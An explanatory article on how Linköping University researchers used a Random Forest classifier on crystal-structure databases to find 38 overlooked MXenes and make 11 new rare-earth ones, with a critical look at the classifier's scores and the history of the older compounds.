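# How Linköping University researchers used AI to find 33 overlooked MXenes and made 11 new ones

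## What MXenes are and what the Linköping team reported

On 29 October 2026, a team led from Linköping University in Sweden reported online in *Science* that it had found 33 overlooked MXenes and made 11 new ones. MXenes (pronounced like "Maxine") are layered compounds of a metal with carbon or nitrogen, in sheets only a few atoms thick. Researchers are trying them out in batteries, catalysts, water purification and coatings that block electromagnetic interference. Other chemists had already made the 33 overlooked compounds, often decades before the word MXene existed, and had described them as something else. The Linköping team found them by searching databases of crystal structures with a machine-learning program.

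The *Science* paper (DOI 10.1126/science.aeh5957) has 14 authors. According to Linköping University's *Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI* (2026), the first author, Ali Saffar Shamshirgar, is a researcher at the university, and the work comes from the group of Johanna Rosén, professor of materials physics there, with colleagues in Estonia and Finland. *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes* (Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study released as a preprint in August, has 12 authors, all at Linköping or Tallinn University of Technology. The Finnish partners are presumably the two people added in the *Science* version, Topias Jussila and Maarit Karppinen. The preprint lists 38 overlooked compounds, the oldest dating from 1949, while the university reports 33. Both give the number of new MXenes as 11.

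According to Linköping University, most of the money came from the European, Swedish and Estonian research councils, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, and WISE, a Wallenberg research programme on materials for sustainability. The team ran its calculations on Sweden's national supercomputers and examined the products with the country's shared electron microscopes. The researchers called the work the Treasure Chest Project among themselves, and "Treasure Chest" is also the preprint's name for the overlooked compounds. Rosén argues for revisiting older research because scientists sometimes announce a great discovery that someone had already made, for example in 1970s Germany.

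### One sheet, and a stack of them

Chemists describe a MXene with three letters. M is a metal, usually an early transition metal such as titanium, vanadium or niobium. X is carbon or nitrogen. T is the termination, the element that covers the two faces of the sheet, such as fluorine, chlorine, bromine or oxygen. Layers of M alternate with layers of X, and there is always one more layer of M, so the outer layers are metal and the termination sits on them. *The world of two-dimensional carbides and nitrides (MXenes)*, a 2021 review by VahidMohammadi, Rosen and Gogotsi, describes types with two, three, four and five layers of metal.

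The Linköping study deals only with the thinnest type, M2XT2, which has two metal atoms, one X atom and two terminating atoms. A single sheet has five flat layers of atoms in the order T-M-X-M-T. In Y2CF2, one of the team's test cases, the order is fluorine, yttrium, carbon, yttrium, fluorine. Each carbon atom sits in a hollow between six metal atoms, three above and three below. The 2 after the T means that terminating atoms fill all the available places on both faces. Many papers write Tx instead, because MXenes made in an acid bath usually carry a mixture of terminations in varying proportions.

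Strong bonds hold the atoms of a sheet together, and much weaker forces hold one sheet to the next. In the preprint's measurements of Tm2CF2, a thulium compound, the pattern repeats every 6.25 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). The gap between the fluorine atoms of neighbouring sheets takes up about 1.43 ångströms of that, which leaves roughly half a nanometre for the sheet itself. A stack one millimetre high would hold about 1.6 million sheets, which agrees with the university's remark that a film a few millimetres thick may contain several million layers.

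A multilayer MXene is a crystal in which the sheets are still stacked. Delamination separates it into single sheets or flakes a few sheets thick. People who call MXenes "two-dimensional materials" usually mean the separated sheets, but much MXene research uses the stacked form, and the Linköping study is about stacked crystals. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues define a multilayer MXene as a layered compound of three elements, built from M2X slabs with the third element on their surfaces, that would yield M2XT2 sheets if delaminated. A compound can therefore meet the definition even if no one has delaminated it.

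Their definition also includes metals that the older one excluded. All 11 new compounds contain rare-earth elements, which are scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides (lanthanum to lutetium). Researchers in the field use the term "MXene" loosely. *Nonlinear Optical Properties of MXenes for Photonic Applications* (Karabchevsky, Watad and colleagues, 2026) still describes MXenes as transition-metal compounds, but its chart of the M elements used in MXenes and their parent materials includes lanthanides from cerium to ytterbium.

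### The 2011 discovery and the etching route

The first MXene was made by accident. According to *mighty mxenes are ready for launch*, an article on Purdue University's engineering site, Drexel University PhD student Michael Naguib was trying in August 2010 to turn a titanium aluminium carbide into an electrode for lithium-ion batteries, but the material would not take up lithium. His advisers, Yury Gogotsi and Michel Barsoum, suggested dissolving out the aluminium to make room, and Naguib tried hydrofluoric acid.

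The starting material was a MAX phase, a layered compound in which slabs of M and X alternate with single layers of another element, A, typically aluminium or silicon. Naguib, Kurtoglu and colleagues (2011), in *Two‐Dimensional Nanocrystals Produced by Exfoliation of Ti3AlC2*, reported that hydrofluoric acid turned Ti3AlC2 into Ti3C2 at room temperature, producing thin sheets, multilayer stacks and rolled-up cones. The name MXene drops the A from MAX and takes its ending from graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon.

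Etching works because the A atoms are less strongly bonded to the metal than the X atoms are. The acid breaks the M–A bonds and dissolves the A layers, leaving the M–X layers intact. The exposed metal atoms then bind to fluorine, oxygen, chlorine or hydroxyl groups (oxygen with hydrogen attached) from the liquid. Terminations form this way in the usual process, which is why they tend to be mixed. Rosén, in an account by the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, compares the MAX phase to a sandwich cake from which the chemist removes the jelly. Etching leaves loosely stacked sheets, which a further step can separate.

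Most laboratories still make MXenes this way, but the method has drawbacks. Hydrofluoric acid is dangerous to handle. Rice University's *Rice lab develops new technique for rapid production of advanced materials* calls the process long and acid-filled. The choice of products is also limited, because the method requires an existing MAX phase whose A layer can be removed. Karabchevsky and colleagues note that chromium and molybdenum tend to bind the A element more tightly than titanium does, and that the harsher conditions needed to remove it can leave the sheets with missing atoms.

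Chemists have found ways around some of these problems. Molten copper chloride removes the silicon from Ti3SiC2 without acid and gives better control over the terminations. Other routes skip the MAX phase altogether. Karabchevsky and colleagues describe one in which titanium, graphite and titanium tetrachloride react at 950 °C in a sealed quartz tube to form Ti2CCl2. The Linköping team's combustion method is also a direct route. Work on these routes also seems to involve looking in old journals. The University of Chicago's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D materials* reports that a forgotten 40-year-old paper helped its chemists find a cheaper and faster way to make MXenes.

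### Why surfaces matter

Every metal atom in an M2XT2 sheet is in one of the two outer metal layers, with only the termination between it and the surroundings, whereas nearly all the atoms in an ordinary lump of metal are buried. Argonne National Laboratory's *From atomic chaos to custom materials* gives catalysis as an example of how this helps. The reaction happens at the surface, so most of the metal in a solid catalyst does nothing, and spreading the active metal over a thin sheet could reduce the amount of platinum or other costly material needed. In a battery, the same exposure gives ions more places to attach.

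The advantage depends on access to the surfaces. In a stacked crystal, most of them face another sheet across a narrow gap, so ions or molecules have to squeeze in between, or the sheets have to be separated first (delamination). A newly made multilayer powder therefore has only the potential for the large surface area that the university mentions for MXenes in general.

Surface chemistry matters at least as much as area, because the termination can change what kind of material the sheet is. Theory predicts that any MXene without terminations conducts electricity like a metal. Adding terminations can open a band gap, a range of energies that no electron in the material can have, turning the metal into a semiconductor. Experiments on the niobium carbide Nb2C clearly show the effect of changing only the terminations. VahidMohammadi and colleagues report that it becomes a superconductor, a material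 that carries current with no resistance, when selenium, sulfur or NH groups cover its faces. They also report that researchers saw no such transition in multilayer Nb2C whose faces were bare or covered with oxygen.

A longer list of MXenes is useful to chemists partly because a new metal or termination may bring properties that the known members lack. In the rare-earth compounds, the team hopes mainly for magnetism and semiconducting behaviour, both uncommon among previously made MXenes.

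### How many MXenes there are

Published counts of the MXenes made so far cluster around 50, but sources disagree on whether the total is higher or lower. Drexel University's *Understanding Orderly and Disorderly Behavior in 2D Nanomaterials Could Enable Bespoke Design* put the number at more than 50 in September 2025. Biby and Musgrave wrote in *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes* in November 2026 that experimenters had made fewer than 50.

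The number of MXenes depends on what is counted. Drexel University and Argonne National Laboratory both took part in a recent project that mixed up to nine metals in one material. Drexel describes the result as 40 MXenes, 30 of them new, while Argonne describes it as 40 MAX phases. Terminations cause more confusion. Lists of MXenes often ignore them, so a titanium carbide with chlorine on its faces and one with bromine share an entry. VahidMohammadi and colleagues estimated that counting each termination separately would raise the number of possible compositions about tenfold.

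The Linköping team counts versions of a MXene with different terminations separately. In the preprint, the team reports adding 49 members to the family (38 overlooked and 11 new), but this total can't be fairly compared with a list of 50 that leaves terminations out, so it doesn't mean the study nearly doubled the family. The 11 new compounds, for instance, involve fewer than 11 metals, because the team made most of them in both a fluorine and a bromine version.

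### Databases, structure files and calculations

A crystal is a small block of atoms repeated in three directions, so a complete description of the block describes the whole crystal. A crystal-structure database is a large collection of such descriptions. The Linköping team searched two of these databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database. Both contain compounds that experimenters have made and hypothetical ones that exist only as calculations. Tags on the entries indicate which is which, but they are sometimes missing or out of date.

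Each description comes as a crystallographic information file, or CIF, a plain text file in a standard format. It lists the lengths of the block's edges, the angles between them, the symmetry of the arrangement and the position of each atom. For Ho2CBr2, a holmium compound and one of the 11 new MXenes, the edges measure 3.72, 3.72 and 9.76 ångströms, and the block contains five atoms: two of holmium, one of carbon and two of bromine. Whatever name the compound was first given, a program can work out from these numbers that the atoms form layers, how far apart the layers are and which element is on the outside.

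Biby and Musgrave found only four multilayer MXenes in the Materials Project, Ti3C2, Ti3N2, V2C and Cr3N2, all listed without terminations. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues searched the same database and a second one, and found 50 compounds that someone had made. The numbers don't conflict, because the two groups were looking for different things, but they suggest that searching for the label "MXene" would turn up few of the materials that a search by structure can find.

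Many of the numbers in these databases come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for calculating the properties of a solid. DFT works with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space, because following every electron in a crystal individually would take far too much computing. It uses an approximate formula for the electrons' effects on one another. The program calculates the energy of a trial arrangement of atoms, then shifts the atoms until the energy stops falling, which gives the predicted structure. Comparing the final energy with those of competing compounds made from the same elements shows whether the material should be stable or tend to break down into other compounds. The same calculation also estimates the band gap and any magnetism.

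DFT usually predicts geometry well. For Y2CF2, the preprint gives a calculated distance of 6.35 ångströms from one sheet to the next, against a measured 6.29, an error of about one per cent. Predictions of whether a compound can exist deserve more caution. Biby and Musgrave calculated 1,040 MXenes without terminations and found that all of them should be unstable against other compounds under ordinary conditions, although chemists have made several of the same carbides with terminations. When they compared 72 of their materials with another database, which had used a different approximate formula, the formation energies differed by an average of 0.15 electronvolts per atom. That is about twice the 0.07 they allow for an unstable carbide to still be worth trying to make.

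The "AI" in the university's headline was a classifier, a much simpler tool than a chatbot. A classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a new item belongs to a class, here "multilayer MXene". The team trained it on 1,050 crystal structures, half of them MXenes and half not, using a method called Random Forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees. Its input was numbers computed from crystallographic information files (CIFs). It did not read any scientific papers, and the preprint describes no use of a language model in the search. When a database had no record of anyone making a promising compound, the researchers searched the literature to check whether someone had.

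## How the database search and the classifier worked

The search started with the entries in two databases and ended with 50 compounds that chemists had already made. It had four steps: a filter on chemical formulas, the classifier, a check of the databases' own tags, and a search of older papers. The table gives the preprint's numbers for each step and follows one compound, the yttrium carbide bromide Y2CBr2, through all four.

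| Step | Done by | Compounds left | Y2CBr2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three permitted elements in the ratio 2:1:2 | Fixed rules | 541 | Passed |
| Score above 0.8 | Classifier | 270 | Scored 0.974 |
| Tag showing that someone had made it | Fixed rule | 33 | No tag |
| Search of the literature | People | 50 (17 added) | Restored through a 1995 paper |

The total of 50 requires 17 compounds from the literature, but the preprint's text names only 16.

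### The databases and the formula filter

The Materials Project, launched in 2011, is a free online collection of calculated crystal structures. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 178,627 materials. Many of these began as published measurements, which the project took from older collections such as the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) and recalculated with DFT. The project proposes hypothetical materials by taking a known structure and replacing one element with another that statistics on existing compounds suggest is a likely substitute. The second database, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD), comes from Northwestern University.

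Because of this swapping, one M2XT2 crystal in a database can lead to dozens of related compounds with other metals and terminations. A search by structure will therefore return many compounds that exist only as calculations, and someone still has to identify the real ones.

The team first filtered the database without machine learning. They kept only entries with exactly three elements in the ratio 2:1:2, and each element had to be on a list of those permitted for its role. The ratio alone identifies X, because X is the only element with a single atom in the formula. M and T each have two atoms, so the lists are needed to distinguish them. In Y2CBr2, for example, carbon has to be X, yttrium is a permitted metal and bromine is a permitted termination. The list for X must have included more than the usual carbon and nitrogen, since the final catalogue includes compounds with sulfur or phosphorus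 in that position.

Simple rules about formulas had cut the entries to 541 candidates before the researchers used the classifier. That is about 0.3 per cent of the Materials Project's holdings, without counting the OQMD.

The filter excludes most of what other researchers call MXenes. The first one, Ti3C2, fails because it has three layers of metal. Sheets that contain two different metals also fail, as do sheets from an acid bath that have a mixture of fluorine, oxygen and hydroxyl on their faces. The four multilayer MXenes that Biby and Musgrave found in the Materials Project fail because their entries have no terminations. The filter can also exclude a compound if a database records it with a little carbon missing, because the ratio is then no longer exactly 2:1:2.

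However, compounds with the same formula pattern can have different structures. The lanthanum compounds La2O2S and La2O2Te both have the 2:1:2 pattern, but the atoms in each layer form triangles in La2O2S, as they do in a MXene, and squares in La2O2Te. The team therefore used the classifier to check how the atoms are arranged.

### From a structure file to a score

A decision tree can't work directly on a list of atomic positions, partly because the same crystal can be described correctly in many ways. Moving the origin of the repeating block changes every coordinate without changing the material. The team therefore converted each CIF into descriptors, numbers that stay the same however the crystal is described. The descriptors covered the crystal's symmetry, the distances between pairs of atoms, the density, and the heterogeneity, which measures how much the atoms' surroundings vary across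 the structure.

For example, yttrium and holmium ions are almost the same size, so the repeating block of Y2CBr2 should be close to that of Ho2CBr2, with edges of 3.72, 3.72 and 9.76 ångströms. The base of the block is a rhombus with angles of 60 and 120 degrees, so its volume is (√3/2) × 3.72² × 9.76, or about 117 cubic ångströms. The five atoms inside have a total mass of about 350 atomic mass units, which gives a density of roughly 5.0 grams per cubic centimetre. The crystal is trigonal, meaning it looks the same after a third of a turn. Atoms are closer together within a sheet than across the gap between sheets.

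None of these descriptors identifies a MXene on its own, because many unrelated crystals have a density near 5 or are trigonal. Using a training set of 525 MXenes and 525 other structures, the classifier learned which combinations of descriptors go with the label "multilayer MXene". The team compared four kinds of model and used the Random Forest for the search.

A forest consists of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the descriptors. The program builds a tree by finding the questions that best separate the two classes. A common way to measure this is the Gini impurity, 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of MXenes and non-MXenes in a group. It is 0 when a group contains only one class and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the classes are equally common, as they were in the training set.

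Suppose that a question about density splits the 1,050 structures into a group of 500, of which 450 are MXenes, and a group of 550, of which 75 are. (These numbers are invented.) The impurities of the two groups are 0.18 and about 0.24, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.21, less than half the impurity before the split. The program then finds the best next question for each group, and repeats this until the groups contain only one class or are too small to divide. A new crystal goes down the tree according to its descriptors and gets the label of the group where it ends up.

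A single tree of this kind fits its training examples closely, including their accidental patterns, and a small change in the data can produce quite different questions. Random Forest addresses this by growing many different trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the training structures, drawn with repeats, and the program considers only a random selection of the descriptors at each split. The accidental patterns then differ from tree to tree and largely cancel out, while real patterns appear in most trees.

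The score is the share of trees that classify the crystal as a MXene. Some software instead averages the proportion of MXenes in each tree's final group, which gives the same score if every group contains only one class. Y2CBr2 scored 0.974, which is the score a forest of 500 trees would give if 487 of them classified it as a MXene. The team set the threshold at 0.8, and 270 of the 541 candidates scored above it.

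### How far to trust the scores

Half of the candidates passed, a high proportion for a search meant to find rare materials. The most likely reason is that the formula filter had already selected for the right kind of compound, and the databases contain many hypothetical compounds made by swapping elements in a structure of this type. But a lenient classifier would give the same proportion, so this result doesn't show that the classifier was accurate.

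The scores also depend on the training set, in which half the structures were MXenes, so they are not direct estimates of the chance that a candidate is a MXene. At face value, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If only one candidate in ten were a MXene, the odds would shrink by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, and the chance would be about 31 per cent. A score of 0.974 would still mean a chance of about 81 per cent. The true share among the 541 was probably well above one in ten, so the correction should be smaller, but 0.8 is still best read as a cut-off that the team chose.

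For the catalogue of overlooked compounds, wrongly rejecting a compound was more serious than wrongly accepting one, because nobody would have had a reason to look at a rejected compound again. Wrong acceptances did little harm because the catalogue was limited to compounds that had been made, and the researchers could inspect the structures of the 50 accepted compounds that met this condition.

The scandium compound Sc2CCl2 was nearly lost in this way. It scored 0.802, although close chemical relatives scored above 0.95. In a forest of 500 trees, its margin of 0.002 was a single vote. Hwu, Corbett and colleagues had described scandium and yttrium compounds of this type together in 1986. Sc2CCl2 may have scored low because scandium atoms have only half the mass of yttrium atoms, which lowers the density, one of the descriptors. If so, the forest had partly learned the typical density of MXenes,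 which is unrelated to whether a crystal consists of M2X slabs with terminations on them.

Such a narrow pass suggests that other real compounds may have fallen just below 0.8. The 271 rejected candidates are few enough to check. Visually inspecting the structures of those with an experimental tag would give a direct estimate of how many real compounds the threshold excluded.

The source of the 525 positive examples is unclear. Experimenters have made around 50 MXenes by the usual count, so most of the positives were presumably calculated structures, but existing collections are not an obvious source for that many. Biby and Musgrave counted 72 MXenes among the 16,905 entries of the Computational 2D Materials Database, a collection of calculated single sheets, while *Machine learning assisted High-Throughput study of M4X3Tx MXenes* (2026) took 275 from the same database. The count depends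 heavily on how researchers define a MXene, but both figures are well short of 525. Biby and Musgrave also describe their 72 as delaminated sheets, whereas the Linköping classifier had to recognise stacks.

If the positive examples came from the Materials Project or the OQMD, some of them could also have been among the 541 candidates. A forest gives its own training examples scores that are too high. When a program draws 1,050 structures from a set of 1,050, allowing repeats, it leaves out any given structure about 37 per cent of the time, so a particular MXene is in the sample for about 63 per cent of the trees. If those trees grew until each group contained only one class, they will all label that MXene correctly, and its score will be roughly 0.63 + 0.37p, where p is the share of yes votes among the trees trained without it.

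By this formula, a compound in the training set would pass the 0.8 threshold with p at only 0.46, so fewer than half of the trees not trained on it would need to vote for it. If Y2CBr2 and Sc2CCl2 were in the training set, Y2CBr2's score of 0.974 would correspond to a p of 0.93, which is still high. Sc2CCl2's score of 0.802 would correspond to a p of 0.46, meaning that the trees not trained on it would have narrowly voted against it. Scores for compounds outside the training set don't need this correction.

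A subtler kind of overlap can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. Researchers usually measure accuracy by training the classifier on part of the labelled set and counting its correct answers on the rest. If the positives include whole families made by swapping elements, almost every structure in the test part has a near twin in the training part, which makes the test easy. Accuracy also depends on the negatives, since a MXene is much easier to tell from rock salt than from another layered 2:1:2 compound. A more demanding test would hold back every compound of one metal, such as scandium, and check how the forest scores them after training on all the others.

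### Would ordinary structure matching have found the same compounds?

Crystallographers have sorted crystals by structure for about a century without machine learning. Compounds with the same arrangement of atoms, such as sodium chloride and magnesium oxide, belong to the same prototype even if their elements differ. If the overlooked MXenes share a prototype with known ones, a program could have found them by comparing structures directly.

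One way to do this is to reduce each crystal to a label. *aflow++* (2022) describes a software package for materials research and explains how the package's XtalFinder module builds such a label. The module determines the ratio of the elements, the lattice type, the space group (the full set of the crystal's symmetries) and the Wyckoff positions. A Wyckoff position is a set of places that the symmetries map onto one another, so an atom in one place requires an atom of the same element in all the others.

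The label for an M2XT2 crystal in its simplest stacking specifies five atoms in the block and space group number 164, which crystallographers write P3̅m1. The X atom has its own position. The two M atoms share a position because the symmetry turns the upper metal layer into the lower one, and the two T atoms share another in the same way. Tm2CF2, one of the 11 new compounds, fits this description in the preprint's measurements, as does the gadolinium compound Gd2CBr2, which Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon (1985) reported with the same space group in *Neue Gadoliniumcarbidbromide*. Searching the 541 candidates for this label would find both compounds without needing a threshold.

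Another approach lays one crystal over the other. StructureMatcher, a tool in the Materials Project's software, does this by reducing both crystals to their smallest repeating blocks and scaling them to the same volume. It then looks for a way to line up the edges within a tolerance (by default 20 per cent in length and 5 degrees in angle) and checks that no atom lies too far from its counterpart. In one mode it ignores which elements the atoms are, so a compound of gadolinium can match one of holmium.

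Gd2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2 match easily. Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon measured edges of 3.82 and 9.82 ångströms for the gadolinium compound, and 3.72 and 9.76 for the holmium one. After scaling to equal volume, the edges differ by only about 1 per cent. In a block of this size, an atom can be almost 0.9 ångströms out of place and the structures still match.

Fluorides are harder to match to a bromide. Fluorine is much smaller than bromine, so the sheets in Ho2CF2 sit closer together, and its block has edges of 3.64 and 6.32 ångströms. Scaled up to the bromide's volume, the block would be about 4.27 ångströms wide and 7.41 high. That height is 24 per cent less than the bromide's 9.76, which exceeds the default tolerance. A search with a single bromide template would therefore miss the fluorides, although their sheets are of the same kind. The researcher would have to add a fluoride template or loosen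 the tolerance.

Stacking causes a similar difficulty. The 1995 paper by Mattausch, Kremer and Simon, which the team used to restore Y2CBr2, is about two forms of the compound, 1T and 3R. In the 1T form, the pattern repeats after one sheet, while in the 3R form, each sheet is shifted sideways and the pattern repeats after three. The two forms have different labels because their space groups differ, but separating the sheets of either would give the same material. Matching needs a template for each form. A forest trained on both can accept either without anyone listing them, and it may also accept slightly distorted versions that no one thought of.

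A label can also group crystals that a chemist would want to keep apart. The symmetry of M2XT2 does not fix the heights of the M and T layers or the ratio of the block's height to its width. In one compound the T atoms may face each other across an empty gap, while in another with the same label they may also bond to the metal of the next sheet. XtalFinder reports the heights and the ratio along with the label, so a further rule about the width of the gap could separate the two cases.

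Computing time would not have been an obstacle. *AFLOW-XtalFinder* (2020) timed several programs on 1,494 pairs of structures and found that XtalFinder averaged 0.28 seconds per pair and StructureMatcher 0.69. At those speeds, StructureMatcher would take about six minutes to compare all 541 candidates with one template, and XtalFinder could compare the entire Materials Project with the same template in about 14 hours.

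Structure matching, with perhaps half a dozen templates and a rule about the gap, would probably have found nearly all of the same compounds. It would also have given a reason for each decision, whereas the forest gives only a score, and the weight of scandium would not have caused problems. For the 541 candidates, which already had the right formula, the classifier was a convenience that saved the team from writing templates and halved the list for the next step. That advantage would grow in a search with a looser formula filter, which would bring in thicker sheets, mixed metals and many more kinds of stacking.

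### Experimental tags and the search of the literature

The next step was to separate the compounds that someone had made from those that existed only as calculations. Only 33 of the 270 had a tag marking them as experimental. (This 33 is the number with a tag, whether or not anyone had recognised the compound as a MXene. It may only by coincidence equal the 33 overlooked MXenes in Linköping University's account of the *Science* paper.)

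A missing experimental tag is weak evidence that nobody has made a compound. The Materials Project marks an entry as theoretical by default, and removes the mark when the entry matches a record that the ICSD labels as experimental. Peking_jo pointed out on the project's user forum, in *Conflicts between theoretical tag and icsd_ids tag*, that many entries with ICSD record numbers were still marked theoretical. The reply was that the ICSD also contains theoretical structures, and that an entry stays theoretical if all the records it matches are theoretical.

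The tags depend on structure matching. In *Definition of "Initial Structure" for experimental structures*, Kyle asked on the same forum how close the project's structures were to the measured ones, and was told that the project adds ICSD tags by matching after it has created an entry. No paper documented the algorithm, and Kyle was referred to the notes in StructureMatcher's code. A real compound can therefore lack a tag for at least two reasons, either because the ICSD has no record of it or because the record fails to match.

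Y2CBr2 may be an example of the second. The title of the 1995 paper gives the formula as Y2Br2C1−x, where the x means that some of the carbon positions are empty. Crystallographers record such positions as partly occupied, which is an average over the whole crystal. DFT can't use an average because it needs each position to be either full or empty. Horton and colleagues explain that the project must build an ordered approximation of such a compound before adding it, and that there is more than one way to do so. For some time, the project also didn't match its entries against ICSD records with partly occupied positions. If the record for Y2CBr2 was of this kind, the database could have contained the right structure and still marked it as hypothetical.

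The team then had 237 untagged compounds to look up, and the literature search restored Y2CBr2 and the others. These included Gd2CBr2, which was untagged even though Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon had published its full crystal structure in 1985. Such papers are awkward to find by formula because the 1995 title is in German and puts the bromine before the carbon, and one online copy of the 1985 abstract omits the carbon the first time it gives the formula. People did this work in the Linköping study, but software could do some of it, since Horton and colleagues mention that text mining has found compositions missing from the ICSD.

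The researchers therefore found about a third of the 50 compounds through their own reading. They also had to decide which of the 50 were already known as MXenes, which left the 38 described in the preprint as overlooked. Without the classifier, they would have had up to 508 untagged compounds to look up.

There is still no evidence that anyone has made the other 220 candidates above the threshold. Most are probably hypothetical, since the search of 237 untagged compounds found papers for only about 7 per cent. Some could still appear in a journal that the databases don't cover, under a formula that lists the elements in a different order.

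## Which compounds had been overlooked, and why

In the preprint, the team sorts the 50 compounds from the search into three groups. Chemists had presented eight as MXenes from the start. Four more were old compounds later reinterpreted as MXenes. The team judged that nobody had recognised the other 38 as MXenes, and these make up the Treasure Chest.

The first group probably includes Y2CF2, which chemists described in 2019 as a crystalline stack of "MXene-like" sheets. The second seems to consist mainly of niobium and tantalum carbides with sulfur or selenium on their surfaces. Boller and Hiebl were working with the niobium carbide with sulfur by 1992. Thirty years later, a team that included Naguib, who had made the first MXene, presented such compounds as a new family of two-dimensional materials.

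### The 38 compounds

| Family | Number | Middle element (X) | Example | Dates of the papers cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxysulfides | 16 | Sulfur | La2O2S | 1949, 1958 and later |
| Carbide halides | 9 | Carbon | Gd2CBr2 | 1985–1995 |
| Nitride halides | 2 | Nitrogen | Sc2NCl2 | 1986 |
| Lanthanum phosphide halides, and compounds of thorium, uranium, zirconium and hafnium | 11 | Phosphorus, sulfur and others | Zr2PTe2 | 1966–2016 |

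(A halide is a compound containing fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine.)

Only 11 of the 38 have carbon or nitrogen in the X position, as MXenes traditionally do. In the oxysulfides, the largest family, sulfur is in the X position and oxygen is the termination. Some compounds in the last row, such as Hf2N2S, contain nitrogen, but it counts as the termination because the formula has two atoms of it. Whether the other 27 compounds count as MXenes depends on whether the definition requires a carbide or nitride core.

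### The oxysulfides

The oldest entries come from the crystallographer W. H. Zachariasen. In 1949 he published the structures of La2O2S, Ce2O2S and Pu2O2S in the seventh paper of a series on the 5f elements, the heavy metals that include uranium and plutonium. Harry Eick extended the family to most of the lanthanides in 1958. In *The Mass Spectrometric Investigation of Neodymium Mono-Thio Oxide*, a master's thesis written under Eick at Michigan State University, Jacobs (1965) reported that chemists had done very little with the compounds apart from making them.

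According to Jacobs, Eick made 13 oxysulfides, one for every lanthanide except cerium and promethium. He started from the ordinary oxides, using carbon disulfide as the sulfur source for lanthanum, neodymium, samarium and europium. For the rest, he decomposed thioacetamide, another sulfur compound, in the presence of the hot oxide. He reported only the dimensions of the repeating block. Zachariasen's cerium compound brings the number of lanthanides to 14. The preprint also cites a 1969 paper on yttrium oxysulfide and a 1978 paper on scandium oxysulfide, which brings the total to 16, the number in the catalogue. Zachariasen's plutonium compound would be a seventeenth, so the team presumably left it out.

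The chemists called these materials "mono-thio oxides", treating them as lanthanide oxides (M2O3) with one of the three oxygen atoms replaced by sulfur (M2O2S). Jacobs wanted to know whether the neodymium compound would also evaporate like the oxide, and its layered structure didn't matter for that question. Between 2,091 and 2,465 kelvins, the compound broke up into gaseous neodymium monoxide and sulfur. Producing a mole of the monoxide this way took about 210 kilocalories, close to the 214 that others had found for the oxide.

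Other specialists went on using the oxysulfides. The 1969 paper on Y2O2S, for example, is about the light given off by europium atoms placed in it. The compounds in this family were overlooked only in the sense that MXene researchers had not thought of them as related to MXenes.

### Chlorides with carbon inside

The nine carbide halides described in the papers the preprint cites are much closer to the usual idea of a MXene. Three are chlorides of scandium, yttrium and zirconium from the group of John Corbett, a chemist at Iowa State University. The other six come from laboratories in Germany.

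Corbett's group was interested in chlorides with unusually little chlorine, such as zirconium monochloride, ZrCl. Each sheet of ZrCl has four layers of atoms, in the order chlorine, zirconium, zirconium, chlorine. The two metal layers touch, and small atoms can fit into the hollows between them. Adding one carbon atom for every two zirconium atoms gives the order Cl-Zr-C-Zr-Cl, which is the T-M-X-M-T order of a MXene. A MXene researcher would call the result a zirconium carbide with chlorine on its faces, whereas Corbett's group saw it as a zirconium chloride with carbon in it.

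The preprint dates Sc2CCl2 to 1986, but *Inorganic Chemistry* had published a report of it in 1983. *Interstitial and intercalation chemistry of the double-metal-layered yttrium monochloride*, from Ames Laboratory in Iowa, describes how chemists sealed metal, metal chloride and carbon into tantalum tubes and heated them at 950 °C for one to three weeks. One product, with a yield above 90 per cent, was ScClC0.5, which is Sc2CCl2 with every number in the formula halved. The chemists also made versions of the yttrium compound that contained carbon and small amounts of an alkali metal, from lithium to caesium. Decades later, researchers came to value MXenes because they can take up metal ions in this way.

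Hwu's 1985 Iowa State dissertation, *Synthesis and characterization of new reduced scandium chlorides stabilized by interstitial atoms*, placed Sc2CCl2 in a larger series. In every compound of the series, a small atom sits at the centre of a distorted octahedral cage with six scandium atoms at its corners. The compounds differ in how much neighbouring cages share corners. The number of scandium atoms per central atom falls from seven in Sc7Cl12N to five in Sc5Cl8C, four in Sc4Cl6N, three and a half in Sc7Cl10C2 and finally two in Sc2CCl2. Each scandium atom in a sheet of Sc2CCl2 belongs to three cages, so the six corners of a cage count as only 6 × 1/3 = 2 scandium atoms.

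Hwu also made the nitride Sc2Cl2N and found that the sheets of Sc2Cl2C stack in two ways, the 1T and 3R forms that also occur in Y2CBr2. But a flat sheet had no special importance to someone interested in how metal cages join up, because it was just one end of the series.

By 1986, chemists at Iowa State were measuring how electrons behave in these sheets. *Photoelectron and extended-Hueckel study of the double-metal-layered zirconium monochloride*, published in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, reported the energies of electrons that light knocked out of ZrCl and the zirconium and scandium compounds with carbon. These measurements agreed well with calculations, and both showed that the zirconium compounds conduct like metals. The chemists also considered which related compounds might exist that nobody had made.

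They wrote the structure of the carbon compound as Ab(c)aB. Capital letters stand for layers of chlorine, small letters for layers of metal, and the letter in brackets for carbon. Whether capital or small, the choice of A, B or C gives the layer's sideways position. This notation fully describes an M2XT2 sheet, and they wrote it 25 years before anyone used the word MXene.

### The German laboratories

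A group including Arndt Simon and Hansjürgen Mattausch at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart made similar compounds with heavier metals. Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon made Gd2CBr2 in 1985 by heating gadolinium bromide, gadolinium and carbon to between about 900 and 1,050 °C. Gd2CF2 followed in 1991, Ho2CF2 in 1992 and Y2CBr2 in 1995. Two other chemists, Schleid and Meyer, reported the chlorides Lu2CCl2 in 1987 and Gd2CCl2 in 1994.

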